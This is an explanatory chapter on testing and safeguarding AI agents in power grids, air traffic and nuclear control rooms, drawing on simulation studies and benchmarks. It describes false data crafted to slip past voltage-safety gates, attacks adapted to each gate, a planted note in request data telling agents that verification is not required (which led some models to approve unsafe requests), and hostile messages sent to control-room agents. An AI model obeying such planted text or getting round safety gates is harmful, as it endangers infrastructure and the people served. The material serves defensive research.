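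Language models that answer questions directly also share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time by chance. The more accurate the models were, the more often their errors matched. When one model graded a less accurate one, it gave too high a score because it marked their shared errors as correct. An operator who asks one language model to review another's switching plan therefore gets less protection than two models with independent errors would provide, even if the models come from different companies.

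A gate that runs a power flow calculation has little in common with a language model, so it probably won't repeat the model's reasoning errors. But using different software doesn't protect against wrong input data, because even two perfect programs will draw the same wrong conclusion from it.

### A feeder with a hidden true state

Xia's paper is the most direct study of this problem for AI agents and their gates, though it is a single-author preprint and all of its results come from simulation. It models a distribution feeder, the local part of a grid that carries power from a substation to homes and businesses. Solar panels that export power to the feeder raise the voltage nearby, so the operator caps each system's exports. In the study, an agent asks to raise some of the caps so that less solar power is wasted, and a gate must check whether any voltage would then exceed 1.05 times its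 nominal value.

Xia used two models of the same feeder, a standard test network of 123 nodes with 26 solar systems added. One model represents the real feeder and is hidden from both the agent and the gate. The other is the operator's model, built from the company's records and supplied with noisy measurements. After each decision, a separate program looks up what the voltages would have been in the hidden model. Xia could then count the unsafe actions that a gate approved because its data were wrong, which was not possible in Rafy's main test of TwinGridShield.

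Xia tested the gates on 1,654 requests and sized each one so that the true voltage would end up close to the limit. The highest voltage was between 1.04 and 1.0495 after a safe request, and between 1.0505 and 1.065 after an unsafe one. Staying this close to the limit made the test demanding, but it also means the percentages do not describe a normal day's requests, most of which might be far from the limit.

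The operator's state estimate uses a few substation and line sensors, demand forecasts, and data that the solar systems send through their manufacturers' cloud services. Xia cites a 2025 study that found 46 vulnerabilities in the equipment and cloud services of three large manufacturers. In the main experiment, an attacker controls only the solar data.

State estimators guard against bad readings by comparing each measurement with its fitted value and raising an alarm if the differences are too large. This works well where many measurements overlap. A distribution feeder has few sensors, so there is little to check the solar data against, and the estimate depends largely on them. Coordinated false data can then shift the estimate without creating large differences. In Xia's tests, the main alarm statistic typically rose by about 0.9, while a rise of about 30 was needed to set off the alarm.

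### Recalculating the claim

Many electricity customers have smart meters that can report their voltage on request. The readings reach the operator by a different route from the solar data, so someone who has broken into a solar manufacturer's cloud service can't change them. Xia built a gate that uses these meters according to three design rules:

1. Recalculate the safety claim from independent readings instead of only comparing those readings with the estimate.
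2. Choose the meters, and predict the effect of the action, from quantities that an attacker cannot influence.
3. Where the records may be wrong, carry out a small part of the action and check that the network responds as predicted.

Suppose the true voltage at a house is 1.043 times nominal, but false data have lowered the estimate to 1.036. The agent's request would raise the voltage by 0.012. An ordinary gate calculates

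1.036 + 0.012 = 1.048

which is below the limit of 1.05, so it approves. Xia's gate asks the meter at the house for a reading and calculates

1.043 + 0.012 = 1.055

which is above the limit, so it rejects the request and refers it to a human operator.

Comparing the meter with the estimate would be a weaker test. The two differ by 0.007, but the meters in the study are typically wrong by about 0.003, and the estimate has errors too. A test tuned to avoid frequent false alarms could accept that difference. An attacker also needs to falsify the estimate at only a few points, as long as those points include the ones where the voltage would exceed the limit.

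If the gate reads the meters with the highest estimated voltages, an attacker can lower the estimate at the critical house so that the gate reads other meters. Xia's gate therefore reads the four meters where the requested action should raise the voltage most, a choice that depends mainly on the request and the feeder's layout. When Xia chose meters by estimated voltage instead, the share of unsafe requests that passed the recalculation rose from 3 to 15 percent.

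The gate then tests its prediction by carrying out half of the request as a probe. Suppose a meter reads 1.035 and the predicted rise for the full request is again 0.012, so the expected result is a safe 1.047. The probe should raise the reading by 0.006. If the reading rises by 0.009 instead, the model is wrong, and the full request could take the voltage to 1.053. If the meter always reads slightly high, the error is the same before and after the probe, so it cancels out of the comparison.

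### What the check prevented and what it cost

The table shows how several gates performed. The last column gives the number of safe requests each gate rejected when all its data and records were correct apart from ordinary measurement errors.

| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, false solar data | Unsafe requests approved, wrong phase records | Safe requests rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate with bad-data alarm | 95% | 42% | 3% |
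| Same, with a margin of 0.5% | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| Same, with a margin of 1% | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Second reading from the solar systems | 94% | 41% | 3% |
| Smart meters compared with the estimate | 58% | 40% | 4% |
| Claim recalculated from smart meters | 3% | 28% | 21% |
| Claim recalculated, then probe | 3% | 12% | 22% |

The ordinary gate calculated correctly, but it approved 95 percent of unsafe requests when its data were false, compared with 3 percent when they were right. Xia's full gate approved 3.1 percent with false data, and none of those requests took the voltage more than half a percent over the limit. The 3.1 percent figure is based on 147 unsafe requests, so the true rate for this attack could plausibly be from 1.3 to 7.3 percent.

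In exchange, the gate rejected 22 percent of safe requests. If a safe request would bring a voltage to 1.048 and the meter reads 0.003 too high, the gate calculates 1.051 and rejects the request. Nearly all of these rejections occurred close to the limit. The gate rejected 56 percent of the safe requests within a quarter of a percent of the limit, but only 1 percent of those between three quarters and one percent away. An operator could save time by using the extra check only for requests that the model predicts will end near the limit, but an attacker who can shift the prediction might then try to avoid the check.

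Reading more meters prevented more unsafe approvals but led to more false rejections. With one meter, the full gate approved 19 percent of unsafe requests under attack and rejected 11 percent of safe ones. With sixteen, it approved 0.2 percent of unsafe requests and rejected 37 percent of safe ones. More accurate meters lowered both error rates. The method is also slow because a smart meter may need minutes to return a reading. It would suit a decision about the afternoon's solar exports but would be too slow for a protection relay.

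In Xia's test, feeding the new readings into the state estimate caught fewer unsafe requests than the direct recalculation, though an engineer might prefer it because estimators are designed to combine measurements. Both methods used the same four meters and were adjusted to reject similar numbers of safe requests. The estimator approved 32 percent of unsafe requests, against 8 percent for the direct recalculation. Because the estimator combined the meter readings with the false solar data, the readings typically removed only 16 percent of the error at those points. In the example, this would move the estimate from 1.036 to about 1.037. The predicted result would be 1.049, and the gate would still approve the request.

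Giving all the solar data much less weight reduced the estimator's figure to about 10 percent, close to the direct check's. This requires engineers to know in advance which source to distrust. When the attacker controlled only data from the systems making the request, the adjusted estimator did better than the direct check, because many genuine readings remained to correct the false ones. The direct check is easier to audit, however, because it requires only one addition and one comparison per meter.

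### False data adapted to each gate

These attacks targeted the ordinary gate. Xia then gave the attacker full knowledge of each gate, including which meters it would read, and chose the most effective of 18 candidate attacks for each request.

This exposed a weakness in Xia's design. The gate took the starting voltage from independent meters, but its model predicted the rise from the solar systems' reported output. False data could therefore make the predicted rise too small, and the probe didn't reveal the error. This version of the gate approved 87 percent of unsafe requests. Xia corrected it by calculating the rise from the export caps that the operator had set, which an attacker in the solar cloud could not alter.

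In a new set of cases, the corrected gate approved 20 percent of unsafe requests. The unadjusted estimator, using the same four meter readings, approved 78 percent, and the version that gave less weight to solar data approved 36 percent. Most of the unsafe requests that the corrected gate approved would have exceeded the limit only slightly. Among requests that would have exceeded it by more than half a percent, the corrected gate approved 1.7 percent, compared with 43 percent for the unadjusted estimator.

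Twenty percent is much worse than the 3 percent from the earlier test, and a more inventive attacker might do better than the 18 candidates. The experiment also shows that a dependency can easily escape notice. Anyone who assesses such a gate has to trace every number in its calculation back to a source, including those in the model that predicts the action's effect.

### When the records are wrong

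Shared evidence can also be wrong without an attacker. Feeders usually have three live wires, called phases, and a small solar installation often connects to only one of them. Over the years, technicians move connections and sometimes forget to update the records. If the records place a solar installation on the wrong phase, the operator's model predicts the resulting voltage rise on the wrong wire.

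With one such error in the records, the ordinary gate approved 42 percent of unsafe requests. Recalculating from the meters reduced this to 28 percent, and adding the probe reduced it to 12 percent. The meters helped less here than under attack because the operator looks up each meter's phase in the same records, so a wrong label affects both the model and the interpretation of the reading. When a meter was already close to the limit, the gate probed with only a quarter of the request, and the unexpected change in voltage was often too small to distinguish from noise.

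A plain 0.5 percent margin did about as well against wrong phase records, approving 13 percent of unsafe requests, but it rejected 51 percent of safe requests instead of 22 percent. Other errors in the records were less dangerous. For example, when a line's electrical resistance to alternating current was higher than recorded, the full gate reduced unsafe approvals from 24 to 10 percent.

Whether evidence is independent therefore depends on what has gone wrong. If an attacker controls the solar data, a second reading from the same systems is worthless because the attacker can falsify it too. If only the records are wrong, the solar systems still report correct voltages, and Xia found a second reading from them nearly as informative as one from a smart meter. An operator choosing a data source for a check has to decide which failures the check should detect, then find data that those failures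 would not affect.

### Agents that checked without being told

Xia also put language-model agents in charge of the requests. Three Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5) could run the state estimate, predict the effect of an action, read smart meters and carry out a probe. The simulated feeder executed whatever they decided, with no gate in place. Xia expected them to fail as the ordinary gate had, because they used the same estimate and model. A simple script that trusted the estimate approved every unsafe request under attack.

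The agents did much better than expected. They read the smart meters in 89 to 100 percent of cases without being told to. When the readings were higher than the estimate, they reduced the request, rejected it or referred it to a person. None of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests under attack broke the limit. The set-up may have encouraged this, because the tools offered an independent source and labelled where each number came from. The attacker also did not try to adapt to the agents' checks. Because the agents were cautious, they released only 68 to 76 percent of the solar power on safe requests with correct data, while the trusting script behind Xia's gate released 96 percent.

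The habit was also easy to disrupt. When Xia added a note to the request data claiming that verification was not required, Haiku approved two unsafe requests in full without reading a meter, and Sonnet approved one after reading meters in the wrong places. Opus was not affected. Writing the checking procedure into the agents' instructions gave no clear overall benefit. When the phase records were wrong, violations fell from four to one for Haiku but rose from one to four for Sonnet, out of 23 unsafe requests each. These numbers are too small to show a real difference. Applying Xia's gate to the decisions the agents made without it removed seven violations across all the models and conditions, and added none.

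In a further study, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate as a tool. In one version using it was optional, and in the other the feeder executed only actions the gate had approved. Both versions used the same cases, including some with false data and the misleading note. When using the gate was optional, Haiku used it in 93 percent of cases and Sonnet in all of them.

Making the gate mandatory did not reduce violations. Each model received 164 unsafe requests with the gate optional and 164 with it mandatory. Haiku had 10 violations with the optional gate and 12 with the mandatory one, while Sonnet had 11 and 14. Chance could easily explain these differences. The requirement could not help because the gate had approved almost all of the actions that led to violations, mostly in cases with wrong phase records. When the gate was mandatory, the solar power released on safe requests was lower by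 5 percentage points for Haiku and 2 for Sonnet, but these differences could also be due to chance.

A script that never called the gate caused 72 violations when the gate was optional and none when it was mandatory, although it then released no power because it never obtained an approval. An operator can't assume that every agent will be as careful as the two in this study, which covered one company's models and at most 50 cases per condition. A mandatory gate protects against an agent that skips the check, but reducing the remaining violations would have required better phase records or a more sensitive probe.

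## Testing agents in simulators and examinations

Xia's simulation hid the true state of the feeder from both the agent and the gate, and tests of whole agents need to hide the system's true state in a similar way. Operators need to test whole agents because nobody can prove much about a large language model, and a gate covers only the limits it can calculate.

### What makes a test result count

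If a supplier reports that its agent kept a simulated grid within limits on 98 percent of 1,000 test days, a buyer should ask how closely the simulator resembles the real grid. If simulated generators respond within a second and real ones need ten, the agent may depend on faster responses than the real grid can provide. The buyer should also ask whether the developers had seen the test days beforehand, because they could then have adjusted the agent to pass those particular days.

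The test result also depends on who or what grades each simulated day. An agent's confident report can't mislead software that reads line currents from the simulator, but it might mislead a language model that grades the agent's written answers. The supplier also has to state the operating domain, because a result based only on days with ordinary demand and complete data doesn't cover a heatwave with failed meters.

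### A digital twin of London's airspace

Project Bluebird, a research partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has worked on all of these conditions. It develops agents that issue clearances, the instructions controllers use to turn, climb and descend aircraft. Pepper and colleagues built a simulator for these agents, a digital twin of the en route airspace that NATS controls from London between 19,500 and 66,000 feet. NATS combines the airspace's 32 basic sectors into 5 to 15 larger ones depending on traffic, and one controller normally gives the instructions in each combined sector.

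The twin draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. It can replay a past day from radar data, which give each aircraft's position about every six seconds. For a test, the researchers give an agent control of one sector. Aircraft outside that sector follow their recorded paths, but once an aircraft enters it, the simulator takes over and the aircraft follows the agent's instructions. The agent sees a wind forecast but not the "true" wind that the simulator uses.

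Climbs and descents are hard to imitate because controllers don't know an aircraft's weight or exactly how its pilots will fly. The standard industry model, BADA, uses an energy balance. Leaving out a correction for air temperature, it is

rate of climb = (T − D) · V · f / (m · g)

where T is thrust, D is drag, V is airspeed, m is mass, g is gravity, and f is the share of spare energy that goes into height instead of speed. BADA gives one answer for each type of aircraft in given conditions. The twin adds realistic variation. In a descent, it sets the drag at height h to

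D(h) = μ(h) + α₁φ₁(h) + α₂φ₂(h) + …

Here μ is the average in past flights, each φ is a typical pattern of deviation from it, and the α values are random numbers whose distribution matches those flights. The twin varies airspeed in the same way. Each set of random numbers produces a different but physically plausible descent.

Pepper and colleagues compared the twin's single best predictions with a week of real traffic in July 2019. For descending Boeing 737-800s, the twin's average error was 566 feet per minute in rate of descent, compared with 1,009 for BADA, and 16.8 knots in airspeed, compared with 23.0. The twin was clearly more accurate, but an error of 566 feet per minute would, after two minutes, put the predicted altitude off by more than the 1,000 feet by which controllers separate aircraft vertically.

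For testing agents, it matters more that simulated flights vary as real ones do. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) compares the durations of simulated descents with those of real descents held back from training. The largest gap between the two cumulative distributions was about 16 percentage points. If 60 percent of real descents finished within a certain time, for example, between about 44 and 76 percent of simulated ones did. It is hard to know whether that is close enough, because the paper sets no failure threshold for this measure and starts from whether the curves look similar. It also gives July to September 2019 as the training period, so these results provide little evidence about winter or about traffic years later.

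Keane and colleagues are organising such evidence into an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence and assumptions. The case is meant to show that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for training and testing agents, not that any agent is safe. The argument follows the data from the original records, through the virtual airspace and the predicted flight paths, to the connection with the agent. An error at one stage affects all later stages. The team does not yet claim to have assured the twin, and describes the case as a map of the evidence they still have to produce.

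The assurance case also defines the operating domain, which excludes military, police and emergency flights. The twin has only a simplified version of the busier airspace around London's airports. It can't yet simulate holding patterns, in which aircraft circle while they wait, so an agent could pass every test in the twin without managing one. It also treats an instruction to fly at 220 knots or more as an instruction to fly at exactly 220.

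Keane and colleagues assume that engineers can assess the twin separately from each agent, but acknowledge that this may be wrong. An agent that trained in the twin may have learned to rely on its errors. A test in the same twin would not reveal this because it would contain the same errors, just as a gate cannot detect a false reading it shares with the agent.

### An examination for controllers

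The project also adapted an existing examination. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes Machine Basic Training, a version of the first course that NATS gives to new controllers. The human course lasts five months and includes about 30 practice exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. Its content follows the requirements of the Civil Aviation Authority, the British regulator.

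NATS assesses 39 of the course's objectives through practical exercises, and others, such as knowledge of aviation law, through written and oral exams. Machine Basic Training starts from the 39 practical objectives, which cover six competencies: safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors. After 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, the researchers dropped communication, because agents send clearances through software and have no radio phrasing to grade, and human factors, which include a trainee's attitude and resilience after mistakes. They also dropped some tasks within the remaining four competencies, such as warning pilots about nearby traffic and negotiating with a neighbouring sector to resolve a conflict.

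Agents can use the practice exercises at any time, but the exam exercises stay hidden, as they do for human trainees. Each agent controls three 30-minute exam exercises. An instructor watches each run and grades every competency as fully, mostly, partly or not achieved, with written reasons. A certified assessor then considers the reports together and rates each competency as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. An agent must be rated satisfactory in every competency to pass. There is no fixed pass mark. One small error is unlikely to cause a failure, but a repeated flaw in technique may.

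Such grades are only useful if instructors broadly agree. To test this, Carvell and colleagues replayed 19 half-hour runs, some by human trainees and some by agents, and at least seven instructors graded each one. The average rank correlation between pairs of instructors was 0.59, where 1 means they ranked the runs in the same order and about 0 means their rankings were unrelated. Kendall's W, which measures agreement across a whole group from 0 to 1, was 0.64. Both values were clearly higher than when the researchers shuffled the scores at random. The instructors were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees.

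These values still allow considerable disagreement. In the exam itself, one instructor watches each run, so a borderline grade could depend on who is watching, although the assessor's review should reduce this risk. Instructors who agree can also be wrong, since people from the same college may overlook the same things.

The researchers have tested two agents. Hawk follows rules based on interviews with experts, which it applies through a decision tree. Falcon plans a path for every aircraft and keeps adjusting the plans, looking for efficient paths that are safe and meet the agreed conditions for leaving the sector. The table shows in which competencies the assessor found each agent satisfactory:

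| Agent and date of exam | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Falcon never let two aircraft come closer than the rules allow, which is 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Hawk also maintained separation throughout, but the assessor listed one unsafe clearance and six failures to *ensure* separation. Ensuring separation means giving instructions that keep aircraft apart even if the controller says nothing more.

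Suppose an aircraft has to climb through the height of another one that will cross its path. A controller could clear it to climb all the way because it should be well above the other aircraft when their paths cross. But if it climbs more slowly than expected, they may meet at the same height. It is safer to stop the climb 1,000 feet below the other aircraft and continue it once they have passed. Both aircraft are then still safe if the radio fails before the climb resumes.

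A program that only counted losses of separation would have given both agents a perfect score on those runs. The twin therefore has a second safety measure, which projects the flight paths forward with wide error margins and checks whether the aircraft would stay apart without further instructions.

The written reports also helped Hawk's developers, who responded to the assessor's criticism of its short-term plans by changing its rules to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. However, the second round appears to have used the same three exam exercises as the first. Even if the developers never saw these exercises, they had read detailed comments on Hawk's performance in them, so the improvement is weaker evidence of how Hawk would handle unfamiliar traffic. Keane and colleagues mention 12 versions of the college's assessment, so a fresh set for each attempt should be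 possible.

### People and machines fail differently

Examiners can test people briefly because they already know a great deal about how people behave. An air traffic control trainee who handles three exercises well will probably notice if the radar picture freezes, and is unlikely to forget tomorrow how to separate two aircraft. Examiners can't safely assume the same of software. Rabanser and colleagues found that language-model agents could succeed at a task in one run and fail in the next. The NATS flight-plan system worked until it received one valid but unusual plan.

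Three runs allow little testing of whether an agent behaves consistently, copes with corrupted data or recognises that it has left its operating domain. These are roughly the machine equivalents of human factors, the competency that Carvell and colleagues left out. They describe translating human factors for machines as a critical part of their future work.

In another respect, the exam may be too strict. Falcon scored lower than Hawk on controlling in the first round because it tends to choose highly optimised paths over the orderly, repeatable techniques the college teaches. An unfamiliar path can still be safe, but rewarding familiar techniques has a good safety reason, because a controller who has to take over in heavy traffic must be able to recognise the agent's plan quickly.

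Machines can also take tests that would be impractical for people. The twin can simulate a single sector at about 50 times real speed, so a half-hour exercise takes 36 seconds and 1,000 variations take ten hours. An instructor would need 500 hours to watch them all, so it would be more practical to screen every run with automatic measures, then have instructors judge the closest calls and a random sample of the rest. This works only if the automatic measures reflect what instructors care about, and the project plans to refine them using instructors' feedback.

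Passing would not make an agent a qualified controller. For human trainees, the course only leads to more advanced training.

### A nuclear control room under hostile messages

Nobody in the Medway exercises tries to deceive the agent. *NRT-Bench* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studies deception in a simplified, text-only simulation of a nuclear control room. Five agents, all run by the same language model, act as a senior operator, a reactor operator, a turbine operator, a field operator and a safety adviser. An outside attacker sends them up to ten messages per session and learns something about the effect of each one before sending the next.

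The simulator tracks six critical safety functions, the basic tasks that keep a plant safe, such as cooling the reactor core. Each function can be intact, degraded or lost, and the attack succeeds if any function is lost. Harm is measured directly from the state of the plant, so no language model has to judge it.

In one experiment, the researchers replayed 149 recorded attack sessions to four models:

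| Model | Sessions in which a safety function was lost | Sessions that defeated only this model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17 (11.4%) | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 (8.7%) | 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 18 (12.1%) | 9 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17 (11.4%) | 8 |

Fifty sessions defeated at least one model, and none defeated all four. Lee and colleagues infer that the models have almost separate weaknesses, and that a panel of different models, each with a veto, might be much safer than any one of them. The results support a more cautious conclusion. If the models failed independently at these rates, we would expect about 55 sessions to defeat at least one model and only 0.02 to defeat all four. It is therefore unsurprising that no session defeated all four, and the failures overlapped slightly more than expected if they were independent.

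Each model was also tested on each session only once. Language models' outputs vary from run to run, so some sessions that one model failed and another passed might have the opposite result if repeated. Lee and colleagues call the panel's perfect score an upper bound and note that an attacker could target the panel's weakest member.

Replaying fixed messages also makes the attacker less dangerous. In a separate experiment, an attack program wrote new messages for each of two models and adapted them during the session. Over 574 sessions per model, GPT-5.4 mini lost a safety function in 23.7 percent and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 37.5 percent. These rates are about two and four times as high, respectively, as in the replay, although the experiments also differ in other ways. The order of the models also reversed, so an operator who chose between them on the replay results would have picked the one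 that did worse against new attacks.

The second experiment also tested safeguards. Ten optional checks, including a requirement that two agents agree on high-impact actions, reduced GPT-5.4 mini's loss rate from 27.1 to 20.2 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate was 36.4 percent without the checks and 38.5 percent with them. The safety adviser made a larger difference. In runs that started in normal operation with all ten checks on, it cut GPT-5.4 mini's rate from 20.8 to 1.4 percent but raised Claude Haiku 4.5's from 33.3 to 43.1 percent. In the logs, the Claude adviser approved many hostile requests that the GPT adviser rejected.

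With about 72 sessions per condition, GPT-5.4 mini's improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but Claude Haiku 4.5's deterioration could be. The safer conclusion is that the adviser protected GPT-5.4 mini and gave Claude Haiku 4.5 no measurable protection. An operator who replaces the model behind an agent would therefore have to test the safeguards again. The percentages are weak evidence about a real reactor because the plant is abstract and Lee and colleagues used a single random seed. Both models are also their makers' smaller ones, and larger models may behave differently.

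### Engineering studies and grid competitions

An agent can also fail at ordinary engineering when nobody is attacking it. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find the most dangerous double outages in a simulated network of 39 nodes. The network has 46 lines and transformers that could fail, which makes 1,035 possible pairs. An agent may run exact calculations for only 80 pairs and must then report the 20 worst.

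A hidden program calculates all 1,035 cases and scores the report. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it is among the true 20 worst, appears in the report and has a calculation behind it in the log. A lucky guess therefore earns nothing. The table shows average results over eight versions of the network with different demand and generation:

| Method | Calculations used | Share of the 20 worst cases found and reported |
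|---|---|---|
| Ranking pairs by how heavily loaded they are | 80 | 52% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 30% |
| Random choice | 80 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 80 | 8% |
| Command-R | 19 | 2% |
| Mistral Nemo | 28 | 1% |

GPT-5.5 did worse than a simple ranking available among its own tools. It could have matched the ranking's 52 percent by calling that tool and checking the first 80 pairs. Its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points across the eight versions. Command-R found 13 percent of the worst cases but submitted a report in only one of the eight versions. None of the language models tried to reduce the overloads by changing the output of power stations, although they had a tool for that.

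Mylonas and colleagues do not present this as a final ranking of models, and their DC calculation ignores voltage. Still, evaluators can use the log to distinguish an agent that searched badly from one that searched well but failed to report. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests how agents retrieve and analyse industrial data, found a similar pattern. Models did reasonably well with one device but struggled to compare several, and many failed after retrieving the evidence they needed. *PowerAgentBench-Dyn* extends such tests to tasks like finding faults in the models engineers use to study disturbances.

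The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, which the French transmission operator RTE began in 2019, test long sequences of decisions rather than separate studies. Most of the agents use reinforcement learning. An agent controls a simulated grid in five-minute steps, so one week requires 2,016 decisions, and the run ends if the grid collapses. Later competitions also disconnected lines without warning. AI4REALNET, a European research project, studies AI for operating power grids, railways and air traffic.

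A long simulation can expose an action that looks harmless at first but causes an overload six hours later. But competitions rank agents by their scores over many scenarios, while an operator also needs to know how badly an agent performed in its worst week. An agent with a slightly lower average score and no blackouts may be the better choice for a control room.

### Searching for failures

Random scenarios can miss the worst cases, as they did for the power-flow networks that Venzke and colleagues checked. Where proof is impossible, engineers can use a search program that looks for scenarios in which the agent fails. They describe a scenario by a list of numbers s, such as wind speed, climb rates and pilot delays, and let m(s) be the smallest safety margin during the run. The program then tries to

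minimise m(s) over all sufficiently plausible scenarios s

A negative margin is a failure.

Suppose an agent tells an aircraft to descend 5,000 feet, and it has four minutes before it comes too close to another. At the expected 1,500 feet per minute, the descent takes 200 seconds and leaves 40 to spare. The search program tries small changes:

| Change | Time to spare |
|---|---|
| None | 40 seconds |
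| Descent at 1,400 feet per minute | 26 seconds |
| Pilot reacts 30 seconds late | 10 seconds |
| Both | −4 seconds |

Neither change causes a failure alone. If each occurs in 1 flight in 100 and they are independent, random testing would produce both together about once in 10,000 runs. A search program can find the combination much sooner because each change reduces the margin, and the program can use that reduction to choose what to test next. This doesn't work if the simulator reports only success or failure.

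Some of the failures a search finds may be errors in the simulator, since a program that looks for extreme results will also find places where the model of the aircraft is wrong. Experts therefore have to replay each failure and decide whether it could happen in reality. The number of failures found isn't a failure rate, because the program selects difficult cases. If the search finds no failures, another search method might still find some.

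Project Bluebird has some of the tools needed to search for failures. Its digital twin can vary traffic density, weather and the geometry of conflicts, and its simulated pilots can misunderstand instructions. The team also uses language models to turn written requests into new scenarios. In tests with 2 to 30 aircraft that did not interact, GPT-5 met every specification after automatic feedback on its mistakes. More complex requests are hard to check automatically, so the team proposes that controllers judge the results. Keane and colleagues list a search for failures among the extra evidence that operational use would require, but have not reported results from such a search.

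### Running beside live operation

Even a good simulator leaves out problems that nobody anticipated. Before an agent gets any authority, operators can give it live data and record what it would have done while people continue to control the system. This is often called a shadow trial, and Simplex included the same step for introducing new control software.

Project Bluebird aims to carry out what Keane and colleagues describe as the world's first live shadow trial of a sector of airspace. The team recently gained access to a live data stream but has not published results from a trial. Working with live data is harder than working with historical records because the agent has to use weather forecasts instead of the weather that actually occurred, and should ideally receive data and respond within one six-second radar cycle. Keane and colleagues also want the system to warn of stale data and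 of conditions outside its operating domain.

A shadow trial has a basic limitation because the agent's decisions have no effect. Suppose that at ten o'clock the agent would turn one aircraft, but the controller tells another to climb instead. The real traffic then reflects the controller's choice, so if no conflict occurs, the controller's solution worked but the agent's is still untested. Engineers can examine the agent's choice by copying the ten o'clock traffic into the twin and simulating what would have followed, but the result again depends on the twin's accuracy.

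Agreement with the controller is also a poor score by itself. An agent that never issued a clearance would still agree with the controller whenever the controller issued none. Reviewers learn more from the disagreements, especially if they judge them without knowing which choice was the agent's. Trials also have to last long enough to include rare conditions, and the arithmetic of rare failures applies to them as to any other test.

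Unlike a shadow trial, introducing a tool that gives advice affects what people do. In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) launched SMART, an $875 million software system that uses AI to adjust flight schedules and reduce congestion. According to WWNO's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), the rollout began with three major airports around Washington, and human controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The controllers' union said it had not been involved in the system's design, testing or implementation, and so could not speak to its effect on controllers. Project Bluebird involved controllers from the start, and their judgement exposed safety problems that a count of lost separations would have missed.

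## Using explanations as evidence about an agent

A test shows what an agent did in the situations tested. Engineers also want to know why the agent did it, because knowing the actual reason would let them predict its behaviour in other situations. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it names what actually determined the agent's action. An explanation can sound plausible without being faithful, and engineers cannot tell the difference from the plant's behaviour. Al-Refai and colleagues therefore distinguish narratives that merely rationalise an outcome from explanations that provide testable evidence.

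### What each kind of explanation can show

| Kind of explanation | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Influence score for each input | Which readings moved the decision most, compared with a baseline | Whether changing one reading would change the decision |
| Counterfactual | A change in the inputs that leads to a different action | Which other changes would do the same |
| Simple surrogate model | A readable rule that usually gives the same action | Whether the agent follows that rule |
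| Log of data and tool calls | What the agent received and which programs it ran | Why it chose the action |
| Written reasoning | Which factors a language model mentions | Whether those factors affected the action |
| Measurement of internal representations | What information a network holds | Whether the network uses it |

The best-known influence scores are Shapley values, which come from a method in game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Let v(S) be the agent's output when the inputs in a set S have their actual values and all others have baseline values, such as their averages. With n inputs, the score of input i is

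φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that does not contain i. The last bracket is the change in output when input i switches from its baseline to its actual value. The formula averages this change over every order in which the inputs could switch. The scores add up to the difference between the agent's actual output and its baseline output, so they depend on the baseline. Thirty inputs have more than a billion possible sets, so practical methods such as SHAP approximate the sum.

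Researchers have applied explanation methods to controllers for grid emergencies. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a study that applied SHAP to one such controller. *Explainable AI in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Emergency Control* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) addresses the same task.

Logs are the most reliable kind of explanation because they record events instead of interpreting them. In Xia's feeder study, for example, the tool calls showed that the agents had usually read the smart meters. But a log can't show whether a reading affected the decision. To test that, an engineer has to rerun the agent with a different reading.

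Measurements of an agent's internal representations can show what information it holds, but not whether it uses that information. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) describes research that looks for neurons, or groups of neurons, that encode a concept. For example, an engineer could train a small classifier to tell from a grid agent's internal values whether any line is overloaded. The classifier might work even if the agent never uses that information. A stronger test would change the internal values to indicate an overload and check whether the agent's action changes. This requires access to the model's internals, so it is rarely an option for a hosted model.

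### Testing an agent's stated reason

Grid operators sometimes shed load, which means deliberately disconnecting some customers to save the rest of the network from collapse. Suppose an agent sheds 40 megawatts and says it did so because the voltage at substation 7 had fallen to 0.88 times its nominal value. If this is the full reason, it leads to two predictions:

1. If the voltage at substation 7 had been normal and everything else had stayed the same, the agent would not have shed load.
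2. If the voltage at substation 7 stays at 0.88 and the other readings change, the agent will still shed load.

The voltage at substation 8 was also low at the time. The table shows three agents that would all have shed load and could all have given the same reason:

| | Agent that sheds load if either voltage is low | Agent that sheds load only if both are low | Agent that sheds load exactly when substation 7 is low |
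|---|---|---|---|
| Substation 7 restored, 8 still low | Sheds load | Does not | Does not |
| Substation 7 still low, 8 restored | Sheds load | Does not | Sheds load |
| Shapley scores for 7 and 8 | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ | 1 and 0 |

Only the third agent gave its full reason. The second left out half of its reason. The first would have shed load anyway, so an operator who strengthened the supply to substation 7 might be surprised when the same customers lost power again.

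The Shapley scores, calculated with normal voltages as the baseline, are the same for the first two agents. For the agent that responds to either low voltage, substation 7 accounts for the whole decision if its voltage is lowered first and for none of it if its voltage is lowered second. For the agent that needs both, the reverse is true. The average is one half in both cases. A reviewer who saw only the scores could not tell whether restoring one substation would have kept the customers connected.

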